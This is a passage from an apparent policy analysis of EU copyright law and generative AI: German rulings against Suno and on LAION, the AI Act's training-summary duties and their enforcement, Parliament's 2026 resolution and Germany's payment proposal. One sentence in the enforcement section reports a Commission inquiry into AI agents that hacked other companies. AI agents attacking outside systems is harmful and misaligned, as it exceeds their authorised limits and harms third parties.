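The same Munich chamber decided the Suno case on 31 July 2026. The case again concerned "Atemlos", this time its music, as well as "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". LG München I (2026) found that Suno had copied recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier against downloads. Suno had trained its model on these recordings in the United States.

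GEMA's staff and lawyers gave the generator each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the judges themselves then compared the music.

The evidence is less clear than in the OpenAI case. GEMA entered the prompt for "Atemlos" 176 times. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA could choose its example from about 350. For "Mambo No. 5" it needed only four attempts. GEMA said that the other recordings also infringed and that it had picked the most striking ones. One close match among hundreds can still show that a model has retained a melody, but not how often ordinary users would hear it.

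The judges again found copies of songs in the model. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that they again held that the mining exception did not cover those copies. Suno had trained its model abroad, but the model was also on servers in Germany, so the court found a copy on German territory. The court also treated offering the generator in Germany as communicating the songs to the public. The Danish expert group wanted EU law to state a similar rule clearly.

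The court also ruled on the training in America. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* says it could do so because German law gives collecting societies a special forum for such claims, which other rights holders cannot use. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) explains that the judges applied American law to the training copies and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. A German regional court's reading of American law does not bind American judges, and it may be the part of the ruling most vulnerable on appeal.

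Reed Smith adds that the provider, not the user, is liable, that compliance with the AI Act is no defence, and that the judgment is not final. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the ruling as confirmation that AI providers must pay creators appropriate remuneration. The court found Suno liable for damages for only four of the six works and set no general fee for training.

### Kneschke v LAION: one photograph among billions

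LAION is a Hamburg association that publishes a free dataset for training AI. To build the dataset, LAION started with an existing collection of image links and descriptions. In 2021 it downloaded the images, used software to check whether each description fitted its image, and removed the poor matches. The resulting dataset contained 5.85 billion image links with descriptions, but not the images themselves.

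One of the images LAION downloaded was a watermarked photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website. Kneschke sued over that download. He did not have to show that an AI model had memorised his picture, and the courts did not examine any model. Headlines that describe him as suing over AI training, such as Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026), are therefore slightly misleading.

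In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim against LAION under the research exception, which allows no opt-out. It rejected LAION's other argument, that the download was a transient or incidental copy. Kneschke had argued that datasets like LAION's make it possible to replace authors, according to the judgment published by Dalloz Actualité (2024). The court left open whether the general exception applied. A lawyer quoted in PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) thought the court seemed willing to accept the agency's opt-out if the case had depended on the general exception.

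The Hamburg Higher Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion on the opt-out in December 2025. According to its press release, it held that both exceptions covered the download. It reasoned that checking whether a description fits a picture means looking for a "correlation", one of the kinds of information in the legal definition of mining. The court considered it irrelevant whether anyone's later training of a generative model would also qualify.

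The court also accepted LAION's work as research. It found that building the dataset was a methodical step towards gaining knowledge later, and that commercial developers' use of the dataset did not change this, because no company had a decisive influence over LAION.

### Opt-outs in ordinary language

The agency's terms forbade visitors to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access its content. The appeal court decided that this ban was broad enough to cover mining and that Kneschke could rely on it even though the agency had written it, but the ban was not machine-readable.

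CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains that, under the court's test, software must be able to interpret the opt-out, not just read its characters, so that it can leave the protected content alone. The court applied this test to the technology of late 2021. It noted that generative AI able to understand such text reached the public only at the end of 2022, and Kneschke had not shown that suitable software existed earlier.

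An opt-out written as an ordinary sentence can still be valid under this ruling, as it can in Szpunar's opinion, but it is hard to know from what date. A photographer who relied on the agency's terms in 2023 would need evidence of what crawlers could understand that year, and few photographers have it.

A developer must prove that there was no valid opt-out, but the rights holder must first explain what the opt-out was and, where necessary, why software could read it.

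Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard it on 3 September 2026. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported a few days later that the judges were poised to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice. They are due to announce their decision on 17 December, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026).

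### How far the rulings conflict

| Act | Case | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading images to check their descriptions | LAION | Lawful under both exceptions |
| Preparing text for training | OpenAI, though not in dispute there | Generally lawful, in the court's view |
| Copying recordings in the US for training | Suno | Infringement under US law |
| Keeping recognisable works in a model | OpenAI and Suno | Infringement |
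| Giving recognisable works to users | OpenAI and Suno | Infringement by the provider |
| Training that leaves no recognisable work in the model | None | Undecided |

A company could therefore lawfully build a dataset in Hamburg and still infringe copyright in Munich with a model trained on it. The two courts would not be contradicting each other, and the Munich judges took their division into phases partly from the first Hamburg judgment.

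The courts disagree about whether later stages can affect the legality of earlier ones. The Hamburg appeal court looked only at the download and treated it as an internal process that did not harm the normal sale of the photograph. The Munich court's remark about unavoidable memorisation makes the legality of training depend on what ends up in the model. If a developer collects works for a model that will certainly memorise some of them, the Hamburg approach could allow the collection, while the Munich remark casts doubt on it.

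The courts also differ on how clear EU law is. The Munich court saw no need to refer questions about the exception to the EU Court of Justice, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice apparently does. The questions it is expected to refer are about text and data mining, opt-outs and research, so the answers may not settle whether a model that has memorised a song contains a copy of it.

### What the rulings leave to lawmakers

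The Munich rulings mainly help owners of famous works, which models are most likely to memorise. A model will probably not retain a recognisable copy of a photograph that appears once in its training data, so the photograph's owner would have no claim over the model, however useful the picture was in training. If lawmakers want to pay everyone whose work contributed to training, they cannot rely on memorisation to identify those people.

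The Munich judges mentioned proposals for a new exception that would allow training in return for payment, but noted that these were not law. In Hamburg, the appeal judges refused Kneschke payment because the legislature had chosen not to provide for any, according to heise online's *AI Training*.

The rulings do little to help rights holders who cannot prove that their works were used in training. OpenAI and Suno did not dispute that the works were in their training data, so GEMA did not have to prove this, which is the hardest part of many claims. The Munich court noted that experts can also detect memorised text by measuring how confident a model is in its output, but this method does not detect works the model was trained on but did not memorise.

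Lawmakers may have to act before the courts finish. If the Federal Court of Justice refers Kneschke's case to the EU Court of Justice in December 2026, and the case takes as long as *Like Company* is expected to, the answer will come around the beginning of 2029.

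## The AI Act's copyright duties

Copyright law, not the AI Act, determines whether a developer may copy a work to train a model. The Act adds administrative duties for providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and offer them in the EU. OpenAI is a provider, but a newspaper that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model does not normally become one.

Two of the duties in Article 53 concern copyright. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, both duties apply to developers of open-source models, although most are exempt from the Act's other documentation duties.

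Those other duties include keeping technical documentation, which covers the origin of the training data, and giving it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must keep trade secrets confidential, so an author who needs evidence for a lawsuit can't get the documentation just by asking for it.

### The copyright policy and the code of practice

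Article 53 leaves the content of the copyright policy largely open. Independent experts filled in the details in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A provider can follow the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply in another way.

Signatories to the code's copyright chapter (reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu) promise to set out their copyright policy in a single document and make someone responsible for it. Their crawlers must not bypass paywalls or visit websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale. They must obey robots.txt. They must also obey other machine-readable opt-outs, but only if a standards body has adopted the format, or if rights holders widely use it and have generally agreed on it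 with AI companies in EU-level talks. Those talks have not produced an agreed list, so robots.txt is the only format the code indisputably covers.

Signatories also promise to use proportionate technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training content. They must name a contact for rights holders and deal with well-founded complaints "within a reasonable time".

The code encourages but does not require some of the steps that would help rights holders most. Companies need not publish even a summary of their copyright policy. The code also only encourages search engine operators to ensure that opting out of AI training does not directly harm a website's place in their search index. While the experts were drafting the code, major rights holders complained that the text "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance", Fortune (2025) reported.

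The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists twenty-one companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta is not on the list. Both still have to meet the copyright duties in Article 53. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

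The chapter also states that following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law, so a company could meet every commitment in the code and still lose a case like GEMA's.

### Models trained outside the EU

Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, every provider offering a model in the EU should comply with the duty to have a copyright policy, wherever the copying for training took place. Lawmakers wanted to prevent companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

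A recital may not be able to do this. In *Nilsson*, a 1998 case about cattle breeding, the EU Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", which does not normally govern copies made outside the EU. A provider could therefore argue that its policy need not mention those copies.

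The Commission could reply that it is regulating a product sold in Europe rather than copying done in America. There is some precedent in a 2016 ruling by the EU Court of Justice, which accepted that the EU could keep cosmetics off its market if their makers relied on animal tests done abroad to prove their safety. The duty to respect opt-outs would also achieve little if a company could avoid it by moving its servers outside the EU.

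The reply is reasonable, but it would help authors only indirectly. If the recital has its full intended effect, the AI Office could act against the provider for an inadequate policy, but the copying in Iowa would still not infringe European copyright, and a photographer could not sue over it under the AI Act.

### The template for training summaries

Providers must use a template that the Commission issued in July 2025 for their public summaries. The table compares the requirements in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) with the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers one of the most capable models on the market.

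| Part of the template | What the provider must disclose | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Contact details, model name, any model it modifies, EU release date | An address in Dublin; a new model, released on 3 September 2026 |
| Size and type of data | One of three broad size ranges for each medium; types of content, languages, latest collection date | The top range for text, images, audio and video; some data from as late as August 2026 |
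| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the rest | Common Crawl, without a link or version; a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether the provider has licences from rights holders, and for which media | Neither yes nor no: "Other", with a remark about "broad partnerships" |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Data from unnamed partners in "a diverse set of domains" |
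| Crawled websites | Crawler names, purpose, behaviour and dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domain names | GPTBot; roughly March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of site but no domain names |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on its users' data, and from which services | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |
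| Other sources | A description | Material that OpenAI, its suppliers and experienced professionals created |
| Opt-outs | Measures to respect them, including the formats honoured | Robots.txt instructions for GPTBot |
| Illegal content | A general description of the measures against it | Automated filters, keyword rules and classifiers |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used for a given medium. Providers rank the domain names they crawled by the amount of content they took from each and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

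### What a rights holder can learn from OpenAI's summary

A newspaper publisher learns that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot, so it can search its server records for the crawler's visits and block it by name in robots.txt. It also learns that OpenAI used Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. The publisher can check Common Crawl's index to see whether its articles are in the archive. But Common Crawl releases new collections regularly, and OpenAI does not identify the ones it used or say which pages its filters removed.

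The publisher cannot find out whether OpenAI trained on its articles. OpenAI lists categories such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals" instead of domain names. News sites are not among them, but OpenAI describes only the "most relevant" sources, so it may have used news sites without listing them.

The collection dates include 2013, but OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and introduced GPTBot in 2023, so GPTBot can't have collected the early material. Either someone else gathered it or the dates refer to something other than collection. The summary lists no other crawler, so a publisher would not know which one to look for in its older records.

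OpenAI discloses little that would tell a photographer whether it respected an opt-out in the metadata of her pictures. It refers generally to "opt-out signals" for public datasets, but the only format it names is robots.txt. It also does not make clear how it treats pirated copies in practice. It says it uses an American government list of notorious piracy markets "as a signal", while the code it signed refers to sites that European courts and authorities have recognised as piracy sites. OpenAI may use European lists too, but does not mention any.

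OpenAI's answers are fairly typical. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had examined 38 summaries by early August 2026 and found that no provider named the specific websites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The group's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Some smaller developers score much higher. The French company Pleias gets an A+ for both, and the Swiss public model Apertus gets an A and an A+.

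Providers can therefore fill in the form properly, but large companies have more reason not to, because a list of websites would help their competitors and people who want to sue them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that the rule on domain names is unclear. Providers do not know whether to rank websites separately for text, images and other media, or how to measure the amount of content. This uncertainty might excuse mistakes in the list, but it hardly justifies not providing a list at all.

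### What even a complete summary would leave out

The photographer could learn from a complete list of domains that a developer had crawled her picture agency's website, but not whether it took her pictures. The Commission decided against making providers disclose individual works because Article 53 requires only a "summary", which under recital 107 should be comprehensive but not technically detailed. The think tank Open Future, which had proposed a stricter template, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad ranges instead of the exact figures Open Future had wanted. A provider in the top range for text, for example, need not reveal whether it used 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.

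The domain list also covers only websites that the provider crawled itself or hired someone else to crawl. A developer that takes the same articles from Common Crawl names the dataset but need not list the websites in it. A company that relies mainly on ready-made datasets can therefore comply fully while telling publishers very little.

The summary does not have to include articles that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question, unless the model is also trained on them. The European Commission acknowledges that such material may strongly influence the answers and matter to rights holders, but says that Article 53 mentions only training.

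A company also does not have to say in the summary whom it has paid. It has to state only whether it has licences and for which media. A publisher preparing to negotiate would therefore not learn from the summary who else has been paid or how much.

The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they trained on content from a domain missing from the list. This would help the photographer and the publisher more than most of the form does, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI's summary doesn't describe a procedure for such requests.

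### Dates and fines

The copyright duties have applied to every new general-purpose model since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models in GEMA's case against OpenAI, belong to this older group. If a provider of an older model cannot find some of the information for its summary of training content without disproportionate effort, it may leave gaps as long as it explains them.

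The Commission could not penalise breaches for the first year, because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and order corrective measures. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Amendments in 2026 did not change these dates. The AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July according to Reed Smith, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The consolidated text of Article 53 shows no amendments, and Germany wants to loosen other parts of the Act.

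### Enforcement so far

Many large companies ignored the summary duty while the Commission could not fine them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by the same researchers in March, reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, although small open-source teams had published theirs.

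The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said these companies had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine for failing to reply.

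The Commission is not known to have gone further than that on copyright. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker still listed the matter as under investigation. The better-known inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is about AI agents that hacked other companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The requests may already have had some effect. The Dublin researchers had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by 2 December. In August they knew of only one Chinese provider with a summary, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published theirs. Meta, which did not sign the code, has published several. Some of the increase comes from new models, and the number of models that seem to lack a summary also rose, from 20 to 46. The count of models without a summary is uncertain because one summary may lawfully cover several versions of a model.

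### No payment, licence or individual claim

The copyright duties in Article 53 are owed to the public, and the AI Office supervises them. A provider meets them by publishing the required summary of its training content and respecting every valid opt-out. The Act does not require it to buy licences or pay authors, and any fine would go to the EU budget.

A rights holder can report a suspected breach through the AI Office's new complaint tool. But under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 108*, the office monitors only the policy and the summary, and does not check whether a developer used a particular work. The photographer could persuade the office that a summary was too vague, but it would not rule on her pictures. For that she must go to a civil court under copyright law, with whatever evidence she has.

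Article 53 gives her no claim for damages either. In Germany she could try to base one on general tort law by arguing that the duty exists partly for her protection. Recital 107 would support that argument, since it says the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights. She would still have to show what loss a poor summary had caused her, which would be difficult without knowing whether the developer had used her work.

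The AI Act partly meets the demand for transparency that ministers made in November 2026, helps somewhat with their demand for enforcement of opt-outs, and does not address their demand for payment. Governments that supported the Act can therefore also find it insufficient.

### Should enforcement come first?

Some governments told the Danish presidency in 2025 that they wanted to see what the AI Act achieved before writing new law. This was a fair point, and it has become stronger in one respect, because companies that had published nothing for months produced summaries around the time the Commission gained the power to fine them. The obvious next step is to obtain the missing domain lists, which the Commission can demand under the present template. It can also revise the template without new legislation, for example to clarify how providers should rank websites.

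It is less certain that the AI Office will do so quickly. The office calls dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission, and plans to continue that dialogue now that it can impose fines. It may also lack staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But a staff shortage is a reason to hire more people, and a new law would give the same office more work.

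The case for waiting is weaker where the ministers want something that Article 53 cannot provide. The Commission says that disclosing individual works would go beyond a "summary", so no revision of the template could give an author that information. A revision also could not require information about retrieved articles, because Article 53 covers only training. A presumption that a developer used a work would change the rules of evidence in civil courts, where the AI Office has no role.

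Even the strictest enforcement of the Act would not give authors a right to payment. Waiting for enforcement results would show whether companies respect opt-outs, which might affect how many authors want a right to refuse rather than a fee, but it would not show whether authors should be paid. A new directive could also take close to five years to reach national law, as the last one did, so even if the Commission started drafting now, it would have several years of enforcement results before any new duty applied.

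## The European Parliament's resolution of March 2026

On 10 March 2026, eight months before the ministers' call, the European Parliament asked the Commission for stronger copyright rules for generative AI. The adopted text, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out Parliament's reasons in 35 recitals and its requests in 29 numbered paragraphs. Some of its strictest ideas appear only in the recitals.

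### From first draft to plenary vote

The rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and negotiates changes to it, was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had also steered the 2019 copyright directive through Parliament. He finished his first draft in June 2025. Members of the Legal Affairs Committee proposed at least 370 amendments, which fill 193 pages of the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025). On 28 January 2026 the committee adopted a compromise version by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. One of the three opponents, Henrik Dahl, belonged to Voss's group, the centre-right European People's Party.

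In the full Parliament, 460 members voted for the resolution, 71 voted against and 88 abstained. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, more than 90% of the voting members of the centre-right, Socialist and liberal groups supported the text. Most of the opposition came from further right. The European Conservatives and Reformists split, and most of the Patriots for Europe abstained. Poland's members divided almost evenly, 21 to 20, although their government signed the ministers' call in November.

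The 2019 copyright directive passed by only 348 votes to 274. Members can support a resolution more easily than a law, because a resolution imposes no obligations on anyone, so a copyright bill might get far fewer votes than the resolution's 460.

### A list of the works used

In the recitals, Parliament wants developers to publish an "itemised list" of every protected work they trained on, while the AI Act requires only a summary. The duty would also cover works that a chatbot retrieves to answer questions, and it would apply to companies that build services on someone else's model. A newspaper with a chatbot based on OpenAI's model would therefore need OpenAI's list as well as its own records.

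Works don't have to be registered to be protected by copyright, so the list would have to include holiday photographs and forum posts as well as novels. No developer could name the owner of every item in a dataset of billions. A list of web addresses is more realistic, since LAION published one for its dataset, but a photographer could only look up pages she already knew about. Parliament does not specify which kind of list it wants.

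The numbered paragraphs are milder than the recitals. In them, Parliament asks for "source documentation", which developers would give to a trusted intermediary, and for a balance with trade secrets. Yet according to the recitals, information about which works a company used is not a trade secret. If the Commission drafted a bill, it would have to choose between these positions.

For retrieval, Parliament wants crawlers to identify themselves to website owners, and it wants AI companies to keep detailed records of their crawling. A publisher could learn from these records how often a company fetched its articles, if the publisher had a right to see them.

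### The presumption of use

Parliament also wants courts to presume that a developer used a protected work if the developer has not fully met these disclosure duties. The developer could rebut this presumption.

Suppose an illustrator notices that an image generator makes pictures very similar to those in her children's books, and sues its developer. At present she normally has to prove that she owns the rights and that the developer copied her illustrations. The resemblance is weak evidence, because copyright does not protect style and the generator could have learned the style from her imitators. If the developer reveals nothing about its training data, she will probably lose.

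Under the presumption, she would have to prove her ownership and show that the developer's disclosure was incomplete. The court would then assume that the developer had used her illustrations. The developer could rebut this by showing that its complete training records contained none of them. If it had not kept such records, it would lose on this point even if it had never copied her work. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to keep records and disclose them.

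She could still lose the case, because using a work does not always infringe copyright. The developer could rely on the text-and-data-mining exception, and if the exception covers training, she would need a valid opt-out. The recitals obscure this distinction by linking the presumption directly to the legal consequences of infringement. The numbered paragraph is a better basis for a law because it refers only to works that "have been used".

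The presumption would also be very easy to trigger. If "fully" is read literally, a developer that disclosed five billion pictures but missed one would not have fully complied, and every illustrator in Europe could invoke the presumption against it. Legislators would need to set a threshold, or limit the presumption to the data the developer had failed to document.

The French Senate's bill requires signs of probable use instead of a breach of disclosure duties. Parliament's version would require less evidence from the illustrator, but it could not work until the EU had created the disclosure duties it depends on.

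Parliament also wants the provider to pay the reasonable legal costs of a rights holder who wins. This would change little, because the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights already generally makes the losing side pay such costs. The illustrator probably worries more about having to pay the provider's lawyers if she loses, which Parliament's proposals don't address.

### Payment for past and future use

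Parliament wants rights holders and AI companies to negotiate in good faith over the price of future use. It opposes a global licence that would let a developer train on everything in exchange for a flat-rate payment. It says rights holders should remain free to refuse a licence and to set their own price.

Parliament is more cautious about payment for past use. It asks the Commission to "examine whether there is a possible solution" for immediate payment where no licensing market could yet develop. It adds that a new licence should not count as compensation for earlier unauthorised use, so a publisher that signed a contract with OpenAI today could still pursue a claim over that earlier use.

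Whether such a claim exists depends on whether the mining exception covered the earlier training. If it did, a duty to pay for that training now would impose a charge on copying that was lawful and free at the time. Legislators would need a strong justification for that, and Parliament does not offer one.

### Licences and the EU Intellectual Property Office

Parliament wants the Commission to help collecting societies set up voluntary licences for each sector, open to individual creators and small companies. The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers EU trade marks and designs, would support the licensing and manage a list of opt-outs in a limited number of formats. Opt-outs that rights holders had already declared elsewhere would remain valid.

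The EUIPO could also be the trusted intermediary that receives developers' documentation. The recitals suggest that it should then notify rights holders when their works appear in it. The illustrator would not have to search every developer's list, but the office would first need to know which pictures were hers, and there is no general copyright register where it could look this up.

Parliament suggests a presumption that a collecting society represents all press publishers except those that prefer to license individually. This could save AI companies thousands of negotiations, although similar arrangements for the press publishers' right have produced few agreements.

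### Special protection for news media

Parliament believes news publishers, journalists and editors should have full control over how AI companies use their work. They should have an effective way to opt out of AI training, and companies should need their "express consent" before using their work for retrieval or in AI products that compete with them.

This is much stricter than Advocate General Szpunar's reading of the present law, because Google would need the publisher's consent even if Gemini's answer copied none of the article's wording.

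Parliament also asks the Commission to consider making AI companies compensate news outlets from which they "demonstrably divert traffic and revenue". Such a payment would not depend on copying, so it could cover purely factual answers. A publisher would still have to show that its readers had left because of a chatbot and not, for example, a new paywall.

These demands are hard to reconcile with another of Parliament's aims, that AI systems should take account of "the full spectrum of press publications". If a large newspaper refuses consent, a chatbot cannot lawfully include its articles.

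### Any model on the EU market

Parliament wants EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI model offered in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. Authorities would have to keep non-compliant models off the market. Recital 106 of the AI Act has a similar aim but concerns only a provider's copyright policy.

A developer that copied a Hungarian article in Iowa would then have to respect the publisher's opt-out or risk losing its European customers. This would close a large gap, but the sanction is severe, and Parliament sets no minimum amount of infringement for imposing it. In theory, the nine song lyrics in GEMA's case could keep an entire model out of the EU, whereas the Munich court only ordered an end to the use of those lyrics.

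Parliament presents this as the way to interpret the existing principle of territoriality. Courts do not have to follow its interpretation, so a new law would have to change the rule expressly.

### How the committee changed Voss's draft

The committee made almost all the important changes. The full Parliament voted on further amendments, but the numbered paragraphs it adopted are the same as those in the committee's report. The table compares these paragraphs with the European Parliament's *Draft report on Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025).

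| Subject | Voss's first draft | Committee and final text |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | Irrebuttable; training only | Rebuttable; training, retrieval and other use in a finished system |
| Interim payment | The Commission should impose it immediately | The Commission should examine payment for past uses |
| Mining exception | Does not cover generative AI; widen it or add a new exception, with an opt-out | Ambiguous; needs swift clarification |
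| Opt-outs | A central EUIPO register | An EUIPO list that can refer to existing catalogues |
| News media | A recital on the role of the press | Four paragraphs on control, consent, payment and media diversity |
| Training abroad | Adapt the territorial principle, in a recital | Apply EU copyright law and bar models that do not comply |

Under Voss's irrebuttable presumption, the illustrator would have won on the question of use even if the developer could prove it had never copied her pictures. The presumption would have punished poor disclosure without helping a court find out what had happened, and judges might well have found it incompatible with the right to a fair trial. In his explanatory statement to the committee's report, Voss himself urged great care in reversing the burden of proof.

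In the same statement, which is not part of the resolution, he proposes a temporary flat-rate fee of 5 to 7% of an AI company's global turnover. The Commission could not have imposed such a fee without legislation. In the text it adopted, the European Parliament instead preferred negotiated prices.

Voss's draft would also have explicitly allowed training on works whose owners had not opted out. The committee removed this but did not replace it with a ban or an opt-in. Parliament therefore left open the same question about the exception that the ministers avoided in November.

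COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, had recommended rejecting the report before the committee vote. Its *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026) argued that the text created more uncertainty than it resolved. After the plenary vote, COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) acknowledged improvements but still called the text incoherent. This criticism has some basis, since Parliament finds current law insufficient and calls for an additional legal framework in paragraph 2, but in paragraph 15 asks the Commission to assess whether current law is adequate, "without presupposing the need for legislative revision".

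### Legal effect

The resolution is not binding. It creates no duties for AI companies, and courts cannot apply its presumption.

Parliament adopted the text as an ordinary own-initiative resolution, so the Commission had no treaty duty to explain why it would not propose a law. That duty arises if a majority of all members, 361 of 720, formally requests a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The 460 votes in favour would have been enough, but Parliament did not invoke that article.

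In a 2010 agreement with Parliament, the Commission promised to report in writing, normally within three months, on what it had done about specific requests in resolutions. Its reply to the March 2026 resolution, the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), neither accepts nor rejects the presumption.

Both sides treated the vote as a step towards legislation. ECSA (2026), which represents composers and songwriters, urged the Commission to take up Parliament's recommendations. Technology companies warned of crippling burdens on European developers, according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026).

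### What the ministers took from it

In their May 2026 note to the Council of the EU, Germany, Spain and six other states cited the 460 votes and quoted four passages from the resolution about the value of culture, the harm from AI and the weakness of current law. They left out the presumption, the itemised list and the ban on non-compliant models.

Parliament puts the cultural and creative sector at about 4% of EU value added and 6.9% of GDP. Those two measures are nearly the same for the whole economy, so the figures must be based on different definitions of the sector. Parliament also refers to "evidence of the widespread violation of copyright rules" by AI providers, but it cites no study or judgment there and acknowledges in a later recital that case law on AI training is scarce. The ministers could use these passages to show political support, but the passages are of little use as evidence.

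The November call shares Parliament's general aims, but the reported demands include none of its detailed mechanisms. A presumption of use would fit under "better enforcement", and an itemised list under "transparency", but the ministers did not commit to either. They also did not mention payment for past use, a role for the EUIPO or a requirement of consent for retrieving news. They did ask directly for a bill, whereas Parliament called for a new framework but also requested another assessment.

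On 1 December, Parliament's Culture and Education Committee adopted recommendations for the Commission's planned AI strategy for the cultural sector, with 21 votes in favour and three abstentions (Schlinger, 2026, *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*).

Parliament and the governments could still disagree about payment. Parliament wants authors to be able to negotiate the price and to refuse the use of their work. Under the statutory right to payment that thirteen states suggested in December, a law or a collecting society might set the price, and authors might be unable to refuse. A statutory payment limited to works without an opt-out would fit the resolution better, because authors who wanted to negotiate or refuse could still opt out.

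## Germany's payment proposal of 27 November 2026

Germany wants AI providers to pay when their systems generate content that competes with human work, the news agency dpa reported on 27 November, a week after the ministers' meeting. The government made the proposal in its reply to the Commission's copyright consultation. That reply was still unpublished a day after the dpa report, according to Cornelißen, so its exact terms may differ from the press reports.

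Stefanie Hubig, whose justice ministry is responsible for copyright, outlined the idea at a conference on 9 November, before the ministers called for "appropriate payment". Germany therefore already had a particular model in mind when its partners joined the call.

### Two routes for rights holders

Providers would pay the fee to collecting societies, which would pay rights holders. Only rights holders who let developers train on their works for free would get a share. Those who object to training could instead negotiate their own licences, as Warner Music has already done with Suno, and Universal Music with Udio, another music generator (Schwarzkopp 2026, *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*).

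Hubig said the fee should apply "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output". A provider would therefore owe money even if its chatbot wrote a crime story containing no sentence from an existing novel. Under present law, GEMA won its Munich cases because ChatGPT and Suno had reproduced recognisable songs.

According to Cornelißen, the government wants the collective route to attract small rights holders, who will never negotiate with a large AI company. It is unclear how they would choose it. If the mining exception covers training, developers may already use a work unless its owner opts out, so not opting out could count as consent. A poet who had never heard of opt-outs would then qualify for payment, but a collecting society would still have to find her. If authors had to register their consent, the society would know whom to pay, but many authors would not register and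 so would not be paid.

A rights holder might also want to treat companies differently. Universal could license its songs to Udio and leave them open to everyone else, but the government may not intend to let Universal collect the fee as well. It is also unclear whether an author who opts out now could claim a share for the output of older models that were trained on her books.

### Why the fee would apply to output

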